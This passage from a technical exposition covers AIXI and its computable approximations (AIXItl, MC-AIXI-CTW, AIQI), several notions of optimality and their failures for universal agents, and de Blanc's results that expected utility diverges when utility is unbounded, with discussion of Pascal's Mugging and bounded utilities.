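| AIXI, value as defined in 2005 | limit computable with a second-level oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

For some reference machines, the last entry cannot be improved to limit computability. With the recursive value, a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable on every reference machine.

### AIXI*tl*

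Limit computability is little help to an agent that has to act now, because its current guess may be far off. Hutter's AIXI*tl* is a computable agent that competes with every program that is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most $t$ computation steps per action.

The difficulty lies in telling which program is best, because the value of a program's policy under the universal mixture is itself uncomputable. Hutter requires each program to output two things at every step, an action and an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. A program qualifies only if there is a mathematical proof that its estimates are never too high. This rules out programs that win by exaggerating. Qualified programs can still come arbitrarily close to the optimal value if they have enough time, because a program can approximate that value from below. The agent then works as follows:

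1. Check every string of a chosen length $l_P$, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates.
2. Discard the programs with more than $l$ bits.
3. At each step of the interaction, run all the remaining programs for $t$ computation steps, and count the estimate as 0 if a program has not answered by then.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Each choice takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of up to 100 bits, this is about $10^{30}$ times as long as running one of them. The initial search through proofs takes time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. This is usually far more time, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

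Hutter proves that AIXI*tl*'s estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. But this result compares proved estimates, not rewards, so AIXI*tl* can choose a mediocre program over an excellent one if the excellent one's quality has no short proof, or no proof at all. The chosen program can also change from step to step, and a program that takes over in the middle of a chess game may be unable to continue the previous program's strategy.

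### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that ordinary computers can run. It samples possible futures instead of searching them exhaustively, and it replaces the universal mixture over all programs with a smaller mixture that a computer can calculate exactly.

For planning, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had already worked well in computer Go. The agent simulates many futures and stores what it finds in a growing tree of histories. In each simulation, it follows the tree to a history it has not yet examined, continues with random actions up to the horizon, and uses the total reward to update the average for every history along the way. Within the tree, it picks the action with the highest sum of two terms, the average reward so far (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and a bonus

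$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

where $T(h)$ counts the visits to history $h$, $T(ha)$ counts how often the search tried action $a$ there, and $C$ is a constant. After 100 visits, an action with 10 tries gets a bonus three times as large as one with 90. The search thus concentrates on promising actions but never entirely drops the others, and its estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search would give. The agent also updates its beliefs inside each simulation. It can therefore find, as in the two-step example, that an action is worth taking for the information it brings.

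To predict, the agent writes its history as a string of bits and applies context tree weighting, a data compression technique. Each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which of the most recent bits to use in predicting the next one. One tree might use only the last bit and keep separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. After $x$ zeros and $y$ ones in a given context, the tree estimates the probability of a 1 as $(y+\tfrac12)/(x+y+1)$, which is 87.5% after three ones and no zeros.

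Smaller trees get more weight, imitating the way AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. If trees may use up to three bits, the tree that ignores the past has weight 1/2 and the tree that uses only the last bit has weight 1/8. With up to five bits there are 458,330 trees, and the number grows roughly as $2^{2^D}$ for $D$ bits. The technique still computes the exact weighted sum over all the trees in time proportional to $D$ for each new bit. As in AIXI, the agent uses its own actions as context but does not predict them.

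*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same agent, claims that this approximation largely preserves AIXI's generality. It does in one respect, since the agent needs no knowledge of the particular task, but its hypotheses can use only the last $D$ bits. If pressing a button locked a door long ago, and nothing in those bits reveals it, the agent cannot represent that the door is locked. AIXI's mixture includes programs that can store such information indefinitely.

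According to Hutter, the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and Kuhn poker (a simplified three-card poker) by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 he wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of 1980s arcade games this way, and he thought a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could do it. The breakthroughs Catt lists, on Atari games in 2015 and Go in 2016, came from neural networks instead.

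## In what senses AIXI is optimal

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning that no policy has a higher value under the universal mixture $\xi$. Bayes-optimality alone does not guarantee that AIXI does well in the true environment $\mu$, where it may never try a good action that it wrongly expects to be bad. Researchers have therefore looked for other standards that AIXI might meet, with mostly negative results.

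### The highest average score

Before the agent has any history, its value under the mixture is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

This is the Legg-Hutter score, or Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AIXI's top score is not separate evidence that it acts well, because the score is the quantity that AIXI maximises.

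The score lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the mixture contains an environment, called heaven, that always gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and another, called hell, that always gives 0. An agent that minimises reward gets the lowest score, but it needs as much skill as AIXI, because replacing each reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns one task into the other.

Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. A finite table can store what AIXI would do in its first $k$ steps, and when $k$ is large, discounting makes the score depend very little on later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that copies AIXI for 44 steps and then repeats one action scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

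### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Every environment has positive weight, so a policy that beat AIXI in this way would have a higher weighted average reward. No such policy exists, because AIXI maximizes that average.

But every other policy is Pareto optimal too, including one that always takes the same action. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that some policy $\pi'$ does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then take different actions after some history that both can reach. Take an environment that first produces the percepts of that history, whatever the agent does. At every later step, the reward is 1 if the agent's next action after that history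 was the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\pi'$, which contradicts the assumption.

This environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if $\pi$ is not. It also has only finitely many states, so the same problem arises in much smaller classes of environments.

### A prior that enforces a policy

Bayes-optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence distinguish between policies, but both depend on the weights assigned to environments, which in turn depend on the reference machine. For prediction, a bad choice of machine adds at most a constant to the total error, but Leike and Hutter prove that no such bound holds for AIXI.

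Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing", and any small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Then define a new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Every environment in $\xi$ still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call its weights a dogmatic prior.

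While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of $\xi'$ give every percept the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ earns 0 if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ has the value $V^\pi_\xi$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as this value stays above $\varepsilon$.

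For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, doing nothing yields 0.02 per step, and pulling a lever would yield 1 per step. AIXI assigns odds of 100 to 1 that pulling the lever means zero reward forever, so it values pulling it at no more than 1/101. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it never makes the single pull that would refute its belief.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can have a Legg-Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the score is computed with a different machine from the one that defines its prior. Some choices of machine also bring the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do badly even at simple tasks. For example, if the reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI's average reward is then 1/3 per bit,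 which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

An agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps can do even worse. For an agent with two possible actions, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that reads $m$ random bits and uses them to keep or flip each of the agent's first $m$ actions before the environment receives them. Whatever the agent chooses, the environment is then equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, so every policy has the same value and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

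Some of these machines are hard to exclude as unnatural. The action-scrambling machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, which is a good reason to reject it, but the dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can run the ordinary machine's programs by adding 7 bits to each. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary machine has to describe little more than the ordinary machine and the policy $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is "do nothing". A rule requiring short interpreters would also need a trusted machine on which to measure their length. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

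Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. They show that nothing in AIXI's definition prevents it from being this timid, but they do not show that an ordinary machine would make it so.

### The self-optimising theorem

Hutter's 2002 self-optimising theorem compares the agent with the best policy in the true environment. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the optimal value in each of them, whatever history it starts from. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is too.

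The theorem covers some important classes, including ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the present state and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's horizon must also keep growing, so that an experiment of a given length takes up an ever smaller share of it.

However, in the class of all computable environments no policy is self-optimising, so the theorem does not apply. For example, suppose an agent has always left a door closed and has received 0.5 per step. Its history fits both an environment where opening the door brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on and one where it brings 0 forever. Let $q$ be the share of the remaining discount weight that falls after the policy opens the door. Compared with the optimum, the policy loses $(1-q)/2$ if the door leads to 1 and $q/2$ if it leads to 0. These losses add up to one half,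 so they cannot both approach zero.

### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, propose a weaker requirement that considers only the histories the agent itself produces. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})$$

goes to zero as $t$ grows. (For random policies or environments, this must happen with probability 1.) It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

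Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy available *from its present position*. An agent that opens the door and receives 0 forever therefore counts as optimal from that moment on, because no policy could do better from there. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for these agents, makes the same point about traps in general.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau's main idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

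*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an example with a Bayesian agent that considers far fewer environments than AIXI. A safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. An uncertain button gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability $1/2$ to the reward staying 0 forever and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each switching step $i$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

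At step 0, the uncertain button has a 25% chance of paying already. Trying it once, and going back to the safe button if it fails, is worth $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$. The safe button alone is worth 0.5, so the agent has to explore at some point. Now suppose it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing. All the switching steps up to 100 are ruled out, and the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. Another attempt lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.45 in the likely case and raises it to at most 1 in the unlikely one, so it is worth at most

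$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.455.$$

The agent never tries the uncertain button again. Waiting does not help, because pressing the safe button gives no evidence about the uncertain one. If the uncertain button starts to give a reward of 1 per step after the last attempt, the agent still collects only 0.5 per step forever.

Exploring more on a fixed schedule cannot make AIXI strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose "up" always gives reward 0.5, "down" always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The next three steps carry 27% of the remaining weight, so an agent about to choose "down" three times in a row loses about 0.14 in value. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do this only finitely often.

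Another environment is identical until the agent has done this for the last time. After that, a third consecutive press of down and every later press of down pay 1 each. The agent acts the same way in both environments, so it never finds the reward and its value stays at 0.5 or less. Always pressing down would be worth 0.81. In general, the construction leaves a gap of at least one quarter.

The proof relies on knowing when the agent's last long experiment takes place. A policy that decides at random when to experiment need not have a last experiment. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores infinitely often, because the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without bound. But the chance that it explores in the next hundred steps goes to zero as $t$ grows, and so does the expected loss.

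The problem is worse for more patient agents. With discount weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps. An agent of age $t$ would have to explore for about $t$ consecutive steps to rule out rewards that appear only after a long effort. If it keeps doing this, its average gap does not vanish, so no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal for this discount.

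### Agents that keep exploring

For geometric discounting and deterministic environments, Lattimore and Hutter found a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal. It keeps a list of all computable environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step $t$, it has a $1/t$ chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts $\log t$ steps. In its first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts and explores for about a hundred steps in total. The bursts get longer so that they eventually cover any number of steps that the agent cares about.

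Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for much simpler problems, also works when the environment is random. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In the button example, the agent always has a small chance of picking an environment in which the uncertain button already gives reward. It then presses the button and learns whether it gives reward.

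More generally, the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps picking it and learns how much reward its optimal policy earns. If a false environment would yield more reward, the agent eventually picks that one too, and discovers the error by following that environment's optimal policy. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its regret (the total reward it loses compared with following the best policy from the start) also grows more slowly than time.

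Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, and for some years nobody knew whether any policy could be so in all computable stochastic environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that an agent called Inq, for "inquisitive", has this property. Inq needs a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting, for example, provides.

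Most of the time, Inq acts like AIXI and maximises expected reward under its beliefs. For every length $m$, it also finds the $m$-step expedition from which it expects to learn the most. It measures learning by how far its beliefs would move, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. At each step, the probability of following a given expedition is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$, which is 1/36 for a three-step expedition. Inq decides again at every step whether to continue, so it seldom completes a long expedition. If it committed to long expeditions in advance, its value would repeatedly drop sharply.

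Inq starts with only a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and the exploration stops costing anything in the limit. The gain can only vanish if Inq's predictions for even the most informative expeditions have become accurate. It then knows the consequences of every course of action within its horizon and can choose the best one. (Inq's starting weights fall slightly faster than $2^{-K(\nu)}$, to make the initial uncertainty finite.)

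### The cost of trying everything

A year later, Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent with such a guarantee must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose the agent has tried one $n$ times and will never try it again. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the true one so far, but in which one more attempt brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in that environment too, so it must make the attempt. The same argument applies for every $n$.

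With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries every computable course of action of every finite length infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the agent cannot achieve a value close to 1 in the true environment, since an agent that already had nearly the maximum could stop exploring. For Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp (an earlier agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough), the conclusion holds without this assumption.

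Some of these courses of action may destroy the agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities to destroy itself eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunities left incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost much of its ordinary ability. Weakly optimal agents face nearly the same dilemma, except that fatal opportunities can continue if they become rare enough.

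Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by leaping from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it troubled him that he might be missing something valuable. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Leike and Hutter had already noticed that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

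Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false. Their theorem does not predict when disaster will occur, and an agent could run for a very long time before it does. But the theorem covers any agent that has to treat every computable environment as possible at the start, so more computing power would not remove the danger.

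In this light, as Cohen and colleagues say, AIXI's failure to keep exploring looks more reasonable. But it doesn't guarantee safety. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or falls into them. Their agent, like one that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor.

### AIQI

AIXI, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent all learn how their environment works and use that knowledge to choose actions. Practical reinforcement learning agents are more often model-free, learning directly which actions lead to high reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

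AIQI predicts the return at each step, which is the discounted sum of the next $H$ rewards, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. For each possible action, it uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to estimate the probability of each return, given the history. It then takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random instead. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

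A return is known only after $H$ steps, so the agent cannot use the latest returns as data. AIQI therefore divides its steps among $N$ separate predictors, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $H = N = 4$, one predictor handles steps 1, 5, 9 and so on. When it predicts the return at step 9, the agent has already received the rewards from steps 5 to 8, which make up the return at step 5.

The predicted returns become accurate for AIQI's actual behaviour. When AIQI picks the action with the highest predicted return, it improves on that behaviour by one step, and the predictions then adjust to the improved behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that, for any chosen $\varepsilon$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that the gap to the optimal value eventually stays below any number greater than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of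 0.9, their conditions allow one random choice per thousand steps, with 1,000 return levels, returns over 66 steps and 104 predictors. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, has this guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below one quarter.

The proof assumes a grain of truth, which here means that AIQI's predictors include the true distribution of its returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's behaviour, and therefore on the predictors themselves, but a known construction can satisfy the assumption.

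Traps are also a problem for AIQI. At every step, it takes each action with probability at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so if it runs forever, it tries every finite sequence of actions infinitely often.

Unlike AIXI, AIQI can also fail to be self-optimising when it learns from a history that another policy produced, even if a self-optimising policy exists. Kim and Lee prove this with a task in short episodes. An episode earns 1 if the agent takes action 1 throughout, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then deviates, and a small sure reward, say 0.2, if it starts with any other action. Suppose the other policy often starts with action 1 but repeats it to the end in only 10% of those episodes. Those episodes then earn 0.1 on average, so AIQI learns to prefer the sure 0.2. AIXI would learn the rule from the same episodes and plan to repeat action 1 throughout.

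Kim and Lee also built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on Kuhn poker, finding a goal in a four-by-four grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays rock again after winning with it. In eight runs of each task, AIQI-CTW did better for a given amount of running time. It chooses each action much faster than MC-AIXI-CTW, which simulated up to 200 possible futures per decision.

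The comparison favours a fast agent, because AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulations on the grid below the original setting to keep the running time manageable, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The experiments also do not test the optimality theorem directly, because they used at most 13 return levels and set $N$ equal to $H$, whereas the proof requires a larger $N$.

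## Why expected utility fails to exist when utility is unbounded

All the results so far assume that every policy has a value. This holds in the standard setting because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum. Peter de Blanc showed that if an agent treats every computable environment as possible and its utility can grow without bound, then under mild conditions no policy has a finite expected utility, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

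### A run of ones

Suppose each percept is a 0 or a 1, and a history has utility $n$ if its percepts begin with $n$ ones followed by a zero. An endless run of ones has utility 0. For every $n$ there is an environment that outputs $n$ ones and then zeros forever, whatever the agent does.

The program for this environment has to contain the number $n$. If $n$ has $k+1$ binary digits, the digits take about $k$ bits, and about $2\log_2(k+1)$ more bits tell the machine where the number ends. The rest of the program is the same for every $n$. For some constant $c$, the environment's weight is therefore at least

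$$\frac{2^{-c}}{2^k (k+1)^2},$$

which is roughly $1/(n \log^2 n)$ times a constant. The utility $n$ is at least $2^k$, so each of these environments adds at least $2^{-c}/(k+1)^2$ to the expected utility. There are $2^k$ numbers with $k+1$ digits, and together they add at least $2^{k-c}/(k+1)^2$. Even if $c$ is 100, the numbers with 121 digits add at least 72, and the numbers with 131 digits add more than 62,000. The sum has no limit. Since these environments ignore the agent's actions, the expected utility is infinite under every policy.

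The expected utility sum still diverges if utility grows more slowly. If a run of $n$ ones is worth only $\log_2 \log_2 n$, a run of four billion is worth about 5. A run of length $2^{2^m}$ is then worth $m$, and a program for it needs to contain only $m$, so the program's weight is at least about $1/(m \log^2 m)$. Summing weight times utility over these runs alone gives the same divergent sum as before.

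Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the same mismatch in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post that grew out of conversations in 2006 with de Blanc and others. A stranger claims to have powers from outside our simulated world and threatens to use them to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. In this notation 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is far larger, but a short program can compute it. The stranger's story is complicated, so its prior probability is tiny, but multiplying that probability by the number of deaths still gives an enormous result. An agent that acts on such products will base everything it does on stories like this one. In the run-of-ones example there are infinitely many such stories, and their contributions have no finite total.

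### The one-shot theorem

An agent could try to avoid the problem with a prior that falls faster than $2^{-K}$. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that this fails for a very wide class of priors. His agent submits a number to an unknown function $h$ and receives a number back. It has already tested finitely many inputs and knows what they returned. The theorem makes three assumptions:

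- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the tested inputs, and each of these has positive probability.
- The prior has a computable lower bound. If we number all programs $\phi_0, \phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, some program can calculate for every $n$ a positive number $\bar p(n)$ that is no larger than the probability of $\phi_n$, provided $\phi_n$ is one of those functions.
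- Utility $U$ depends on the number that comes back, and its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

The prior does not have to be computable. AIXI's weights satisfy the second assumption because the complexity of program number $n$ is at most about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ plus a constant.

The expected utility of an untested input $k$ is the sum of $p(f)\,U(f(k))$ over all hypotheses $f$. De Blanc proves that infinitely many terms of this sum have an absolute value of at least 1. A series can converge only if its terms approach zero, so no order of summation gives a finite result.

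The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Let $B(x)$ be the largest number that any of the programs up to number $x$ returns on input $k$, ignoring programs that never halt. For every computable function $f$, $B(x)$ exceeds $f(x)$ infinitely often. If it did so only finitely often, we could add a constant to $f$ to get a computable function $g$ that is never below $B$. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so we could write a program, with number $x$, that returns $g(x) + 1$. Then $B(x)$ would be at least $g(x) + 1$, which contradicts $g$ never being below $B$.

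The rest of the proof turns large outputs into large utilities:

1. For each program number $n$, write a new program, number $G(n)$. On tested inputs it returns the known outputs. On any other input it runs program $n$ on $k$, waits for the result $v$, and then searches for a number whose utility is at least $v$ in absolute value and returns it.
2. Writing this program down does not require running it, so $G$ is computable even though some of the new programs never halt. Let $q(x)$ be the largest value of $1/\bar p(G(y))$ for $y$ up to $x$, rounded up. This is computable too.
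3. Therefore $B(x) \ge q(x)$ for infinitely many $x$. For each such $x$, take the program $u \le x$ that returns $B(x)$. Hypothesis $G(u)$ has a utility of at least $B(x)$ in absolute value and a probability of at least $1/q(x)$, so their product is at least 1 in absolute value.

Because $B(x)$ grows without limit, these terms come from infinitely many different hypotheses. The argument does not depend on how fast the prior falls, so even a prior that gives program $n$ a probability proportional to $2^{-2^n}$ has the same problem. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

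### Repeated interaction

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives forever. An environment is now a function that returns the next percept given all actions so far. The hypotheses include every computable environment, each with positive probability, and may also include uncomputable ones. As before, the prior has a computable lower bound.

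Utility is a function of the whole infinite sequence of percepts. It must be *computably unbounded*, but it need not be computable. For utility unbounded from above, this means that a program can read the beginning of a percept sequence and, for some beginnings, return a lower bound on the utility of every continuation. These lower bounds must get arbitrarily high. In the run-of-ones example, a program that reads 1110 can return 3.

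The proof follows the same steps, with environments in place of functions. Each environment first repeats the percepts that the agent has already received, then sends a sequence with a guaranteed utility of at least $B(x)$, and fills the rest of time with some arbitrary percept. It pays no attention to what the agent does, so the conclusion holds for every policy:

| Utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy |
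|---|---|
| from above | undefined or $+\infty$ |
| from below | undefined or $-\infty$ |
| in both directions | undefined |

In the first case the positive terms add up to infinity. If the negative terms have a finite total, the expected utility is $+\infty$. If they add up to $-\infty$, the expected utility is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no value. Utility in the run-of-ones example is never negative, so the expected utility there is $+\infty$.

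An infinite expected utility is hardly more useful to the agent than an undefined one, because the agent cannot use it to rank two policies that both have it. Undiscounted reward sums have the same problem.

### Why more data do not help

Evidence eliminates many of the extravagant environments over time, but for any finite history there are others that reproduce it exactly and deliver their large utilities afterwards. Such an environment assigned probability 1 to everything the agent has seen, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability is its prior divided by the total probability of the data. That total is at most 1, so the posterior is never lower than the prior.

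These environments may start with very little weight, because their programs have to store the agent's past. Storing a thousand random-looking bits of history adds about a thousand bits to a program and divides its weight by about $2^{1000}$. But that factor is the same for every environment that stores this history, and an infinite sum divided by $2^{1000}$ is still infinite.

Expected utility does exist once the agent's observations determine its utility. For example, if utility is the number of ones before the first zero, an agent that has seen 1110 has a utility of 3 whatever happens next. De Blanc therefore requires utility to be unbounded over the sequences that begin with the agent's actual history. If utility were instead the length of the longest run of ones anywhere in the sequence, no finite history would determine it.

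### The disputed counterexample

In 2011 a post on the forum LessWrong, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, presented an unbounded utility function with a finite expected value. It considers the functions

$$f_i(k) = \big(2(1 - 2^{-k})\big)^i, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, \dots,$$

gives $f_i$ the probability $3/4^i$, and sets utility equal to the output. Since $f_i(k)$ is always below $2^i$, the expected utility of any input is below $3\,(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots) = 3$.

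The arithmetic is right, but the example violates the theorem's first assumption. De Blanc defines $S_I$ as the set of *all* computable functions that agree with the tested inputs $I$, and every member must have positive probability. The post instead treated $S_I$ as something one could choose. One commenter described a function that agrees with $f_4$ on every tested input and differs from it on all others. This function is computable and fits the data as well as $f_4$ does, so it belongs to $S_I$ if $f_4$ does, but the post gave it no probability. The post's author conceded the point. A further objection, that $S_I$ would be too large for all its members to have positive probability, also fails, because there are only countably many computable functions.

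Another commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell because the computable lower bound is a strange requirement. The bound must assign a number to every program, including programs that never halt and so describe no hypothesis. This requirement excludes some priors, such as one that divides each hypothesis's weight by its utility. That prior has no computable lower bound because the programs that produce the terms in de Blanc's proof have utilities that grow faster than any computable function. But AIXI's prior meets the requirement, and the run-of-ones argument gives the same result for that prior without using a Busy Beaver function.

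### Bounding the utility function

De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence. The drawback is clearest in a story from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives $10^{50{,}000}$ years with probability less than $10^{-21}$.

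Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive properties. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a vast enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility is unbounded and timid if its utility has an upper bound.

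Suppose $y$ years of life have the bounded utility $y/(y+100)$. A guaranteed 100,000 years is then worth slightly more than 0.999, while a 99.9% chance of a longer life, however long, is worth less than 0.999, so the agent refuses the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas add that under such "timid" theories, events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can influence may change which action is best. They are especially sceptical of a lower bound on utility, since each further year of suffering seems no less bad than the last.

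A bound alone also does not make the agent's priorities sensible. Suppose the utility in the run-of-ones example is capped at $2^{100}$ and $c = 10$. Runs of between $2^{99}$ and $2^{100}$ ones contribute at least $2^{75}$ to the expected utility. All runs shorter than $2^{60}$ together contribute less than $2^{60}$, which is less than 1/30,000 as much. The expected utility exists, but almost all of it comes from runs of more than $10^{18}$ ones, so the mugger only has to name a number near the cap.

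The main argument *for* a bound is that unbounded utility causes trouble even without a universal prior. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers outcomes $X_0, X_1, X_2, X_4, \dots$ in which each step up is so large that an even chance of the next outcome or $X_0$ is better than having the present one for certain. Take the lottery

$$X_\infty = \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac14 X_1 + \tfrac18 X_2 + \tfrac1{16} X_4 + \dots$$

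If we now replace each outcome with an even chance of $X_0$ or the next outcome, every part of the lottery improves. But the total probabilities are still $\tfrac12$ for $X_0$, $\tfrac14$ for $X_1$, $\tfrac18$ for $X_2$ and so on, so the lottery is better than itself. To avoid this contradiction, we have to give up the sequence of ever-bigger outcomes, the principle that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, or preferences over such lotteries.

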